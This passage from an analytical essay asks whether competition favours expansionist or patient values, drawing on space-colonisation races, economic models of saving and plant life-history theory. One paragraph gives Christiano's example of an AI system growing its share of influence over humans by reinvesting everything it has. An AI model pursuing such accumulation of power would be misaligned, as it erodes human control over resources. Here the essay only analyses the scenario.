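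Who ends up with a region then depends on how much of the passing front each type made up and the fraction of oases where it left settlers. Suppose two types each made up half of the front, and one left settlers at one oasis in a thousand while the other left them at one in ten thousand. If their settlers spread equally well afterwards, the first type would end up with about ten elevenths of the region. A type that left no settlers would get none of it, however well it had raced. Hanson thinks the race selects only weakly against leaving settlers, so what the settlers care about could be fairly arbitrary.

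Hanson connected this with Shulman's argument in a comment on Shulman's post. He agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody had burned. But he said the group would need a lot of foresight and self-control, because it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first and use an oasis only once the front had moved too far ahead for that oasis to make much difference to the race. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That seems right, but the people who design the probes still need the foresight.

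### How much an agent should burn

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers the weight of instructions. Carlsmith's objection, from a 2025 talk, is about what the racers are willing to destroy. A Locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to use the galaxy, whether for happy people or for paperclips, has a strong reason not to. Two such agents could agree not to burn galaxies for speed, but a Locust would refuse.

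An agent with no rivals nearby would burn very little of its resources to travel faster. Travelling 1% faster lets it reach about 3% more space in a given time, since volume grows with the cube of distance. If that extra speed required burning the same fraction of every galaxy, the agent would come out ahead only if the fraction were below about 2.9%. But if a Locust is nearby, an agent that refuses to keep up may lose nearly everything.

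A toy calculation suggests how far the agent should go. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Locusts hold one galaxy each, and M other galaxies are unclaimed. Each side wins unclaimed galaxies in proportion to what it burns on sending probes. The Locusts burn their entire galaxy. If the Eudaimonians burn a fraction b of theirs, they end up with

(1 − b) + M × b/(1 + b)

The first term is how much of their old galaxy they keep, and the second is what they win. The total is highest when b = √M − 1, if that is between 0 and 1. With four or more unclaimed galaxies, they should burn everything, as the Locusts do. With two, they should burn about 41%, and with one or none they should burn nothing.

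So while plenty of space is unclaimed, wanting to use galaxies is no reason to burn less than a Locust. The incentive to burn is even stronger in a longer race, because each new galaxy also helps to win others. Shulman similarly expected the Eudaimonians to join in the burning early on, if it made them noticeably faster, and to cut back as the universe filled up, since they would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

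The Locusts do gain an advantage near the end. With two unclaimed galaxies, the Eudaimonians win only 29% of the new territory and finish with the equivalent of 1.17 galaxies, compared with 1.41 for the Locusts. But the Eudaimonians start to hold back only when there is little left to win, so this handicap has less time to compound than one that applies from the start.

A civilisation also ends up with less when it cannot bargain with its rival. Two Eudaimonian civilisations could agree to burn almost nothing and divide the unclaimed galaxies equally. With four unclaimed galaxies, each would finish with three, while a civilisation facing Locusts would finish with two. With a hundred, each would finish with 51 instead of 50. In this calculation, Locusts do serious damage only if racers must burn a large share of all they will ever hold.

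### How much speed a galaxy can buy

Sandberg's estimates suggest that racers wouldn't need to burn nearly that much. Suppose a civilisation sets aside resources of mass R for a launch, makes a fraction f of them into probes, and converts the rest into energy to accelerate the probes. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. The probes' energy of motion is (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is a quantity from relativity that grows without limit as speed approaches c. Setting these equal gives γ = 1/f, and the speed works out as

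v = c√(1 − f²)

Burning half the launch resources gives about 87% of the speed of light. Burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. Each further increase in speed is smaller and leaves fewer probes.

Interstellar gas and dust also limit how fast probes can travel. Sandberg calculates that a cube-shaped probe one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, about 99.7% of the speed of light. Heavier shielding and narrower designs raise the limit but don't remove it. Launching probes would take relatively few resources. With the mass of one solar system, a civilisation could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of a million billion stars in a supercluster, at about 96% of the speed of light. This assumes perfect conversion of matter into energy, far beyond present technology, but even a much less efficient launch would use only a small part of a galaxy.

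If this is right, Carlsmith's Locust can't gain another 1% of speed by burning a galaxy, because it would reach the speed limit first. But Sandberg notes that rivals who are all at the limit can still send more probes, each with some chance of arriving first, and this could use up any amount of resources. My toy calculation describes this kind of race.

Frequent stops also give selection more chances to favour the fastest seeds. Hanson's seeds can't cross a million light years in one voyage, so they stop often and go through many generations. In the long-range expansion that Sandberg and a colleague had described earlier, probes travel directly to other galaxies, so selection has only a few generations in which to work.

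### Holding what one has begun to use

In Shulman's plan, the Eudaimonians eventually stop racing and start making people happy. They then have to guard their territory while spending on happiness what a neighbour could spend on weapons. If guarding it takes too many resources, the plan's assumption that the contest ends is wrong.

Pure expanders make this problem worse. Once the reachable universe is full, they can grow only by taking resources from others, so the Eudaimonians would face the most pressure just when they begin to spend their resources. Carlsmith adds that Locusts would be happy to build weapons forever, so nobody could persuade them to end an arms race.

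Hanson's 1998 model leaves out differences in the resources needed for defence. In 2008, Hanson assumed that defence has the advantage, because travel uses so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take far more than the oasis is worth, leaving the attacker smaller. Long-range weapons might take few resources, but they would probably destroy an oasis rather than capture it, and a target can evade them by moving unpredictably. This assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the rest of his model.

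Sandberg also assumes that invaders stay away, but for a different reason. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn its own resources rather than let an invader have them. The invader would have spent its own resources on the attack and gained nothing. Sandberg notes that this works only if the invader wants the resources. The threat should deter an expander that wants to own more and more territory, but not one that only wants resources to disappear, since burning them would achieve its goal.

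A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defence about an 80% chance of having the advantage, and therefore estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the expected value of the future. The commenter reasoned that everything in space is far apart and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect a place with a small part of its resources unless an attacker uses far more.

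The 80% is a personal judgement, and the step from there to 20% is rough. It assumes that the loss is total if attack takes fewer resources than defence, and zero if defence takes fewer. But the race could waste resources even if defence takes few, and the Eudaimonians might save something even if it takes many. Carlsmith said people often tell him they're confident that war in space favours defence, and he was surprised by their confidence.

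The same commenter gave some reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so a civilisation could defend itself only by using less efficient ones. Attackers might also set off chain reactions, for example by making stars explode. The worst possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter estimated a chance of around 40% that agents in our universe could cause it. Vacuum decay would not gain an agent any territory, but it would suit one that makes threats or wants to destroy everything.

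Fear of attack could waste resources even if nobody attacks. A commenter on Shulman's post suggested that the need for defence might spoil very long-term plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. The owners could use the resources up quickly instead. But Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰, so a civilisation that fears attack might keep all its territory but lose most of the territory's value.

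### Whether anyone would launch a pure expander

The discussion so far has assumed that the Locusts are in the race from the start. When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that this is slightly unfair. To show that good values can lose, he gets to choose an opponent with any possible set of values, and he chose one that wants what everybody else hopes to avoid. The real process that produces competitors may never produce an agent that wants only growth.

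People might not deliberately build an agent that wants only growth. A participant in the discussion of Shulman's post argued that launching the first probes would take a huge effort, and that few people would support probes that only make more probes. Backers would want something in return, such as protection, scientific information or an outpost that eventually does something they care about. Carlsmith worries about a more gradual process. An agent that comes to value growth a little for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, so selection could produce expanders that nobody designed.

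There may also be a deadline for preventing this. In Hanson's account, while the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, later expeditions are richer and better equipped, so they can overtake anyone who leaves early and breaks the rules. Once growth and invention slow down, people at home can no longer catch or punish the colonists at the front. The competition will then be among colonists who have already left, with whatever mix of values they hold.

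*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) extends the worry beyond agents that want only growth, because some values encourage expansion more than others. An agent that hates the idea of polluting space, for example, will probably settle less of it than one that loves settling. Other things being equal, the civilisations and AI systems that control the most resources will therefore tend to have values that favour expansion. Buhler considers this trivially true and is unsure only how strong the effect is.

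The thesis separates selection between civilisations from selection within one, and Shulman's story covers only selection between them. All his Eudaimonians stay Eudaimonian, and they race against outsiders. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation can have a much larger effect, unless the civilisation fixes its values before values that favour expansion have spread. Advanced AI could make this internal selection faster and stronger.

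In a reply to a commenter, Buhler described a civilisation in which some people want to expand no matter what and others want to expand only if it is safe. If the two groups race separately, the careful group probably loses. If its members join the other group's missions to make them safer, they slow the missions down, and in time only those who don't push hard for safety remain. The careful group could avoid this by putting off its concern for safety, but it wants the expansion itself to be safe.

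Buhler thinks Shulman's argument is the better of the two reasons considered for expecting weak selection, but calls it "far from unassailable". One commenter thought that selection would be extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, since strong selection requires many different agents competing for a long time. Another pointed out that with very efficient propulsion, even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel at nearly the speed of light. A more expansionist one could hardly go faster, which fits Sandberg's point about a common speed limit.

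Someone else gave an example in which patience wouldn't help. Suppose that reaching the most advanced technology meant covering half of one's planets with computer chips, and one civilisation found this abhorrent and refused to do it. Rivals that had no such objection would overpower it. The civilisation could take another route to advanced technology if one existed, but if there is only one route, any civilisation whose values forbid a step along it loses, however long it is willing to wait.

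### What a world of expanders would be like

Carlsmith isn't sure about the usual assumption that, if pure expanders won, the universe would contain nothing of value or a great deal of suffering. An expander has to build spaceships, solve new problems and compete with other clever agents, so he expects a world of expanders to contain a lot of intelligence and continued learning. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, such a world would also contain a lot of consciousness. Hanson likewise says that frontier colonists could find happiness and nobility in their hard lives.

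Other good things seem less likely to survive. Pleasure may accompany getting what one wants, but Carlsmith finds this harder to believe. Cooperation among equals benefits both sides, so something like friendship might last, but kindness to the weak brings no similar benefit. There would still be wars. He worries more generally that when two things merely tend to occur together, intense selection for one usually produces it without the other.

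The world might at least be varied. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but not on land. Expanders might therefore keep changing and specialising, as organisms in an ecosystem do, rather than filling space with copies of one best design. But an audience member suggested that the most efficient expander might start a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith thought that rivals would probably force expanders to stay intelligent, but he didn't rule out the blight.

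He compared such a future to wild nature, which people already disagree about. But he thinks this future is likely enough to be terrible that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

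## How competition selects for patience

The Eudaimonians in Shulman's story keep up with the Locusts only because they are willing to wait billions of years before they make anyone happy. Few people would wait that long for anything. Ines plans to go sailing at sixty. A neighbour who is willing to leave his money in his shop until he is ninety will probably end up with more of the street's trade than she has, whatever he plans to do with the money.

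This follows from how savings grow. If an agent earns a return r on its wealth each year and spends a fraction s of it, its wealth grows at r − s. Growth therefore depends on how soon the agent spends, but not on what it buys. Two people with opposite ideals stay equally wealthy if they spend at the same pace, while someone who spends sooner falls behind even a person with the same ideals. How soon an agent spends depends largely on its time preference, the rate at which it discounts what happens later, which is low for a patient agent. Someone with a rate of 2% a year values a pleasure next year about 2% less than the same pleasure today.

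Christiano accepted this exception from the start. He wrote in 2013 that natural selection selects for patience, and he gave three examples. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it. People who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence on that rather than on winning today. He expected that after a thousand years of efficient selection, influence would lie with whoever cares today about what happens then.

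Paul Christiano's 2019 essay on strategy-stealing gives a numerical example. Suppose an AI system has 1% of all resources and invests everything, while humans have 99% and invest a tenth of it. The humans then invest 9.9 units to the AI's one, so the AI ends up with about 9.2% of the influence. It gains influence without a better strategy because the humans spend the rest of their resources on other things.

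### Thrifty families and improvident ones

Economists have studied this kind of contest for almost a century. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined a country of families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family saves as long as the interest rate is above its discount rate, because the interest more than makes up for the delay. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate runs down its capital, then borrows, and its spending falls towards the least it can live on. The country reaches equilibrium only when no family wants to change its spending, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss, Ramsey meant the point where more income adds no enjoyment.

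This happens only if the families last. Ramsey also considered people who don't care about their heirs, start work with nothing and spend their savings on an annuity. Patient people still save more than impatient ones during their lives, but they die with nothing, so the capital they hold as a group stays constant at a given interest rate. Patience brings a growing advantage only where wealth and the habit of saving both pass to the next generation, which is Lewontin's condition of inheritance.

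Ramsey's reasoning covered only an economy that has already settled down. Becker (1980) proved the conjecture for that case in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, using a model where households cannot borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else spends exactly what they earn in wages. The interest rate equals the most patient household's discount rate, so that household has no reason to change its holdings, and the rate is too low to make saving worthwhile for anyone else. According to *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013), Truman Bewley proved in 1982 that if people can borrow freely, all but the most patient households consume nothing after some date, because they have already spent everything they will ever earn.

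Mitra and Sorger asked whether an economy will reach Becker's outcome from any other starting point. If time is continuous, it always does, and the most patient household owns everything after a finite number of years. It may not if time advances in steps, since earlier papers, including two by Sorger, had described cases in which wealth fluctuates forever, sometimes chaotically. Another described a case in which even the most patient household's wealth keeps falling back to zero. The result therefore depends partly on the seemingly harmless choice of how to model time.

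A simple case gives an idea of the speed. Take two families that live off investments with the same return, and suppose that each doubling of a family's spending adds the same amount to its satisfaction (economists call this logarithmic utility). Such a family spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate, whatever the interest rate is. If the rates are 2% and 3%, the ratio of their fortunes after T years has changed by a factor of

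e^(0.01 × T)

Starting from an equal split, the patient family has 73% of the combined wealth after a century, 88% after two centuries and 99% after about 460 years. The yearly disadvantage d is one percentage point here, which is ten times the disadvantage in the first section's example and about ten billion times the one Shulman estimated for his probes.

In Becker's model, impatient households end up owning nothing, but they still earn wages. If machines did all the work, those wages would disappear, and a household's share would depend on what it owned. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that money would stay important, because abundance would still be finite and an economy with many traders would still need prices. A universal basic income, which the essay lists among the usual answers to mass unemployment, would replace wages. Impatient households would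 still own no capital, but they could live on the basic income for as long as somebody kept paying it.

Faster growth alone would not speed up the sorting. In the example of the two families, the return on capital cancels out, so the split reaches 99:1 after about 460 years whether investments earn 4% or 30% a year. But automation could widen the gap in discount rates, since an AI system that invests on its own account might not discount the future at all.

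### What else a market selects for

Patient people can still lose their money if their beliefs are wrong. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in economies with complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every possible event, such as a drought or a crash, only discount rates and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. Other things being equal, the market favours people who learn from evidence by the rules of probability and who didn't rule out the truth at the start. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) had already shown that among equally patient people who decide for themselves how much to save, accurate forecasters drive out the rest. Inaccurate forecasters could survive in an earlier model by Blume and Easley, in which everyone followed the same savings rule.

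Selection for accurate beliefs does not favor some final values over others unless those values are tied to particular beliefs. For example, a sect that expects the world to end in ten years has little reason to save, so its other teachings lose influence along with that prediction.

In a growing economy, it also matters how quickly extra resources lose their value to an agent. In 2008 the economist Hongjun Yan combined the three influences in a survival index:

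ρ + γg + δ²/2

Here ρ is an investor's discount rate, g is the economy's long-run growth rate, and δ measures how wrong the investor is about that growth. γ measures how fast an extra pound loses value as the investor gets richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 0 for an investor who values every extra pound equally. The investor with the lowest index ends up with nearly all the wealth.

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and nobody is mistaken. An investor with a discount rate of 1% and a γ of 3 has an index of 7%. An investor with a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1 has an index of 5%, and wins despite being less patient. The loser expects to be rich later, when another pound will mean little to him, so he spends more now. Selection can therefore act on what agents want as well as when they want it, because an easily satisfied value has a high γ. If growth stops, the middle term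 (γ times the growth rate) disappears and only patience and accuracy matter, in line with Blume and Easley's result.

Real markets are incomplete. Tom can't insure against every misfortune or sell a claim on his future earnings, so he may save in case he falls ill, however impatient he is. Blume and Easley found that their conclusions can fail in such markets, and that who survives can then depend on what people gain from different amounts of consumption. Impatient people may therefore survive, but this does little to support accumulate-then-spend, which requires that survival not depend on preferences of that kind.

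The theorems have also needed corrections. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to a theorem meant to identify when a trader's share of wealth shrinks to zero. Blume and Easley later showed that the survival conditions in their own papers and Sandroni's are necessary but not sufficient. The patient still win in the simplest case, where markets are complete and people differ only in patience.

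### The patience that evolution gave people

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that natural selection should have made human beings only moderately patient. That is less patience than one might expect after billions of years of competition, if competition favours patience.

Imagine a woman of 25 who can give something up now so that her daughter will have more when she is 25 herself. The daughter has an even chance of carrying any particular gene of her mother's. A rare gene that disposes women to make such sacrifices therefore spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. At the point where selection neither favours nor opposes the gene, the return over one generation is exactly double. If a generation lasts T years, the yearly rate i is given by

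e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T

Rogers used a generation length of 28.9 years, from 1906 Taiwanese records, and got a rate of 2.4% a year, which he thought agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates. For a growing population, one has to add the growth rate, but he took that to be close to zero for most of prehistory.

The discount rate also varies with age. In a fuller version of the model, where the investor doesn't know in advance which relative will benefit, a woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9% a year. Over twenty years her average rate should be 3.2%, so a benefit at age 40 is worth slightly more than half as much to her as the same benefit now. For delays of more than fifty years, people of all ages should discount at about 2%.

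One objection is that people seem much less patient than this. In a blog post on Rogers's paper, Jason Collins notes that measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year. He also reports that the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes argued that no particular rate follows from the analysis. Rogers considered a single gift between a mother and daughter at the same age, but the mother could help at 20, at 30 or at both, and her children differ in age. The rate also depends on the chance of dying at each age. Rogers warned that his short derivation assumes the mother has reason to pass on anything at all.

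For accumulate-then-spend, the exact 2% figure matters less than its source, which is that children share half their parents' genes. An agent that makes exact copies of itself is fully related to them, so in a population of constant size, Rogers's formula gives a discount rate of zero for a gift to a copy of the same age. This fits Christiano's view that selection would favour patience once agents could shape their successors directly. Humans' modest patience is therefore weak evidence about how patient such agents would be.

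A commenter on one of Hanson's posts thought Rogers had missed the main reason people leave little for their future selves, which is that those selves will be old. On this view, creatures that reproduced asexually would be impatient as well. Agents that do not age would also lack this reason for impatience, although any agent has some reason to hurry if it might lose its savings.

A discount rate of 2.4% a year halves the weight of the future every generation, and reduces it to less than one part in ten billion over a thousand years. Someone who really discounted at that rate would give up almost nothing today for the sake of the year 3000, and would lose influence over that year to anyone who cared about it.

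### Why long views have not won yet

Hanson agrees that people and institutions neglect the distant future, and finds this puzzling. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that investments have long earned returns well above the rate of economic growth, so a church, family or nation with a long view could buy future influence cheaply by saving and reinvesting, yet few seem to do so. One possible explanation is that genes still govern culture, so cultures discount the future by about a factor of two per generation, as Rogers's mothers do. Another is that groups have learned that people plan badly over long periods and steal from any large pile of savings. Or cultures may not yet have found a reliable method of long-term planning, except in a few areas such as winning converts and raising children in a faith. Hanson leans towards this last explanation.

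He expects the neglect to end. *Long Views Are Coming* describes how planning has lengthened so far. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and today's organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. He thinks that if competition continues long enough, actors that care about the distant future and can plan for it will emerge and come to dominate. He gives no date for this extrapolation, and going from planning a few years ahead to planning for centuries is a much larger step than the earlier ones.

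One obstacle is that nobody is held accountable for long plans. A manager whose five-year plan fails may lose her job, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career before anyone finds out whether it worked. Hanson suggests prediction markets as a remedy. If ordinary people can't learn to take long views, he would consider creating organisations that they do not tightly control and selecting those that are best at growing their assets. He admits that he is wary of powerful organisations with preferences unlike those of living people. His wariness is justified, because an organisation that reinvests everything and has nobody entitled to spend the proceeds is hard to distinguish from a pure expander.

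A long view also makes competition more demanding. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson writes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to work, eat or keep her friends, and can spend the day making art. If she cares about the next ten years, she has to do all of these and compete for a job. A nation can borrow freely during a two-year emergency, but over a century it has to watch how its debts, savings and birth rate compare with its rivals'. Similarly, patient agents who accumulate then spend may keep their long-term values, but they have less freedom than impatient ones in how they live in the meantime.

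### How much of an agent's values is left

Most people care about both the near and the distant future. Ruth wants to play the piano this afternoon, and she may also want there to be music in a thousand years. Selection for patience works against the first wish but not the second, provided she saves for it. This doesn't contradict the premise of common means, which covered only values about the later future. But it does mean that the argument that competition leaves values intact applies to only part of what people care about.

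Christiano was fairly optimistic about the values that would remain without people's near-term interests. He thought they would look much like the moral views people profess, and that people would mostly agree after reflection. He guessed that a future shaped by everyone's long-term interests might be about ten times worse by his own standards than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. Patience may well go with particular values, since people who found dynasties and religions plan for centuries, while someone who wants to relieve the pain of people alive today has to act within their lifetimes.

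Christiano replied that the loss happens only once. He suggested treating people's values as a mixture and counting only the long-term part. If people devote a tenth of their resources to that part, humans lose the other nine tenths at the start, but the remaining tenth competes on equal terms from then on. In his example, the AI's share would rise to 9.2% and stay there.

That works if people keep the two parts separate. If they split what remains a second time and again invest only a tenth, the AI has about half of everything, and after a third time it has 91%. People have new near-term wishes every day, and each new generation brings its own. Suppose a family starts with as much wealth as a rival that discounts at 1% a year, and the family discounts half of its concerns at 1% and the other half at 5%. If it puts half its money into a separate fund for each, it always has at least half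 as much as the rival, because the patient fund keeps pace. If it keeps all its money in one fund and spends 3% a year, it has about 14% as much as the rival after a century and 1% after 230 years. So a family that can bind itself and its heirs takes the loss once, while one that can't loses more every year. Wei Dai's worry about one-time losses also remains, because people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term more weight from the start, when they have already spent the difference.

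A modest tax on wealth can also stop patient savers from ending up with nearly everything. In the example of the families with rates of 2% and 3%, suppose a government takes 1% of all wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally between them. If neither family changes its habits, the patient family's share settles at about 71% instead of approaching 100%. With a 2% tax, it settles at about 62%.

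But the tax works only on people who can't escape it. A country that taxes its savers may invest less than a neighbour that doesn't, and selection would then continue between countries. The tax would also be hard to collect from colonists who had already left for other stars. Patient people also have the most reason to influence what the tax will be in a hundred years, as Christiano's remark about government implies. Relying on taxes therefore requires an authority over all the competitors, much like the global control of evolution that Bostrom proposed and that accumulate-then-spend was supposed to make unnecessary.

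Defenders can also point out that patience beyond the end of the contest gives no advantage. If spending becomes safe in fifty years, a person who cares only about what happens sixty years from now has as much reason to save for those fifty years as one who cares only about the next million years. Selection for patience removes people who won't wait fifty years but doesn't distinguish among the rest. How much this helps depends on how long the contest lasts.

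In a race through space, it may last far too long for ordinary human patience. Take an agent to which every additional galaxy is worth as much as the last, so that it has the strongest reason to keep expanding. At a constant speed, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time, which means that after t years its holdings are growing at a rate of 3/t per year. It gains by waiting only while this rate is above its discount rate ρ, so it stops expanding and starts to spend after

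t = 3/ρ

At a discount rate of 2%, that is 150 years. An agent would need a rate below 0.00000003% a year to keep going for ten billion years, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. People who think that happiness matters equally whenever it occurs have a rate of zero and could wait that long. Almost anyone who discounts the future at all would stop before leaving the home galaxy.

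## Growth before reproduction in living things

Many living things build up resources before they reproduce, though animals may not do so for anything beyond survival and offspring. An oak grows for decades before it produces acorns, and a salmon feeds at sea for years before it lays eggs. Biologists have worked out when delaying reproduction in this way is advantageous.

Life-history theory studies how organisms divide their energy between growth, survival and reproduction. In accumulate-then-spend terms, a plant that uses today's sunlight to grow a leaf is saving, because the leaf will catch more sunlight tomorrow, while a plant that uses it to make a seed is spending.

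In 1954 the biologist LaMont Cole posed a puzzle about this choice. If every seed survives, an annual plant that leaves eleven seeds and dies multiplies elevenfold each year. A perennial that leaves ten seeds a year and lives forever multiplies at the same rate, because the parent survives along with its ten offspring. Living forever therefore adds no more to population growth than one extra seed a year, which makes it hard to explain why so many plants are perennial. Eric Charnov and William Schaffer answered in 1973 that most seeds die. If one seedling in a hundred survives its first year and four adults in five survive each year, adult survival adds as much to population growth as eighty extra seeds a year.

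In 1970 Madhav Gadgil and William Bossert modeled the choice between growing and reproducing as a trade-off at each age. More reproductive effort produces more offspring now but reduces later growth and survival. Whether an animal should breed once or many times depends on how steeply the gain and the loss rise with effort. During the same decade, biologists began using optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the best course of action over time. Dan Cohen used it to find when an annual plant should flower. H. M. Taylor and colleagues proved in 1974 that the reproductive schedule whose carriers multiply fastest also gives a newborn the most expected offspring, provided that earlier offspring are given more weight when the population is growing. Jan Kozłowski later extended the models to organisms that live through many seasons.

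### When an annual plant should stop growing

A seedling weighs one gram at the start of a season of T days. Each gram of plant produces g grams of new material a day, which can become leaves or seeds. The plant has a chance m per day of dying, but seeds it has already made are safe. If V is the plant's expected weight, R the expected weight of its seeds, and u the fraction of new material that goes into growth, then

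dV/dt = ugV − mV

dR/dt = (1 − u)gV

*Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* gives the reason for looking for the best schedule. After many generations of selection, the survivors should be close to the best available schedule, though no plant has calculated anything. Johansson and Bolmgren (2019), in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?*, explain the best date by asking what an extra gram of leaf is worth:

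1. With τ days left, the plant can turn a gram of new material into a gram of seed or a gram of leaf.
2. If the plant makes only seeds from then on, the leaf adds g grams of seed a day for as long as the plant lives. The chance that it is still alive after s days is e^(−ms), so the leaf adds (g/m)(1 − e^(−mτ)) grams on average.
3. While this is more than one gram, the leaf is the better choice. Once it is less, the seed is better. The figure only falls as the season runs out, so the plant should switch once and completely.
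4. Setting the figure equal to one gives the time left at the switch:

τ = (1/m) · ln(g/(g − m))

If nothing threatens the plant, the leaf adds gτ grams, and the plant switches to reproduction when τ = 1/g. Silva, Hansson and Johansson (2024), in *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition*, credit Cohen with this simpler rule and other biologists with the version that includes losses.

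The table shows the results for a plant that grows by a tenth a day (g = 0.10) in a season of 100 days.

| Chance of death per day | Days left at the switch | Average seed if it waits | Average seed if it starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8,103 g | 10 g |
| 0.02 | 11.2 | 1,221 g | 4.3 g |
| 0.08 | 20.1 | 4.9 g | 1.2 g |
| 0.10 or more | all 100 | – | 1 g or less |

In the last row, the plant can expect to die before a gram of leaf produces a gram of seed, even in an endless season. Any organism whose risk of death is at least as high as its growth rate should reproduce from the start.

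A safe plant that grows until the last ten days and then switches to making seed produces about 800 times as much seed as one that never grows. The timing doesn't have to be exact. A plant that switches with 20 days left still makes 74% of the maximum, and one that switches with 5 days left makes 82%, but one that never switches makes no seed.

At an 8% daily risk of death, plants that wait still produce about four times as much seed on average. Only about one in 600 lives to the switch to reproduction, but it grows large enough to make up for all the others. A type of plant with many members can withstand such odds because selection acts on the average across them.

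The model also fits annual colonies of social insects, such as wasps. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* describes a colony that begins with a single queen doing all the work. Workers correspond to leaves because they bring in food for raising more workers, and the sexual offspring that found next year's colonies correspond to seeds.

### Danger to savings and danger to offspring

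The effect of danger depends on the assumption that seeds are safe once the plant has made them. Suppose instead that they stay on the plant until autumn, and a passing cow eats the leaves and seeds together. A seed is then as likely to be lost as a leaf, so the danger gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In Silva and colleagues' equations, the switch returns to 1/g days before the end of the season, however large the shared danger is. If seeds are in more danger than leaves, the plant should switch later still. At g = 0.10, if only seeds are at risk and the plant loses 5% of them a day, it should switch with about eight days left.

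Danger favours early reproduction only to the extent that offspring are safer than the parent. Charnov and Schaffer's reply to Cole depends on the opposite case, in which the parent is safer than its seedlings and benefits from protecting itself.

Neighbours can also change when a plant should flower. In a dense stand, a plant that keeps growing a little longer than the others shades them, so competition favours flowering later than a plant would alone. In Silva and colleagues' model, with the default values, a plant without competition spends a third of the season making seeds. With competition, each plant spends only about a sixth of the season on this and makes about 18% less seed. The plants would all do better if they all flowered earlier, but any plant that did so alone would be shaded.

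### Why many organisms grow and breed at the same time

According to *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* (Wenk and Falster, 2015), models in which growth and reproduction both give proportional returns always favour a "big bang", in which a plant switches all its surplus energy to reproduction at once. Most long-lived plants do not do this. In the studies that Wenk and Falster reviewed, only two species did. Eight raised the share gradually to a plateau, and five of the longest-lived kept raising it throughout their lives. European beech, for example, starts by putting about 9% of its surplus energy into reproduction and ends at 43%. The review covers only the few species that had been measured, but they are enough to show that the simple model is incomplete.

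One omission is that reproduction can have diminishing returns. Wenk and Falster describe a cactus whose flowers attract insects, so it loses a larger proportion of its flowers as it puts more energy into flowering. Each seed therefore takes less energy to produce from the first flowers of the season than from later ones. A plant in this position should produce the early flowers and put the rest of its energy into growth.

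A toy version gives the numbers. Suppose that putting a fraction q of a day's energy into flowers yields √q times as much seed as putting in all of it. Let λ be the amount of seed that the day's energy would eventually yield if it all went into growth, in the same units. The plant should choose q to maximise

√q + λ(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/(4λ²), up to a maximum of 1. Early in the season, when growth is worth twice as much as flowering (λ = 2), the best share is about 6%. When they are worth the same, it is 25%, and when growth is worth half as much, it is 100%. The value of further growth falls steadily as the season runs out, so the plant shifts gradually instead of switching.

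By contrast, *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation-dependent fecundity and survival* predicts an all-or-nothing switch when most of the danger comes with the first bit of reproductive effort and further effort adds little. Pacific salmon seem to fit this, because they have to swim up a river to lay even one egg, and the journey weakens them so much that there is little point in saving energy. They stop eating, breed once and die within weeks. Agaves grow for ten years or more, then send up a flower stalk several metres tall and die. One explanation is that pollinators prefer the tallest stalks, so a stalk half as tall would produce much less than half the seed.

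Some bamboos grow for as long as 120 years, then flower together over a wide area and die. Rats and birds can't eat all the seed from a mass flowering, but they could easily eat all the seed of a bamboo that flowered alone. The best time for one bamboo to put its stored resources into seed therefore depends on when the others do.

Long-lived organisms in seasonal climates may also alternate between growth and reproduction. Kozłowski and Janusz Uchmański found that the best schedule can be to grow first and then breed within each year, with growth taking up less of the season every year.

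Uncertainty about the season can have a similar effect. If a type of annual always flowers in September and its seeds last only one winter, a single August frost will wipe it out, however well it does on average, because the frost kills every plant at once. Johansson and Bolmgren note that when the season's length varies and plants can't adjust to it, the best schedule may include some early reproduction as insurance. In the study of insect colonies, however, variation didn't necessarily favour a gradual shift.

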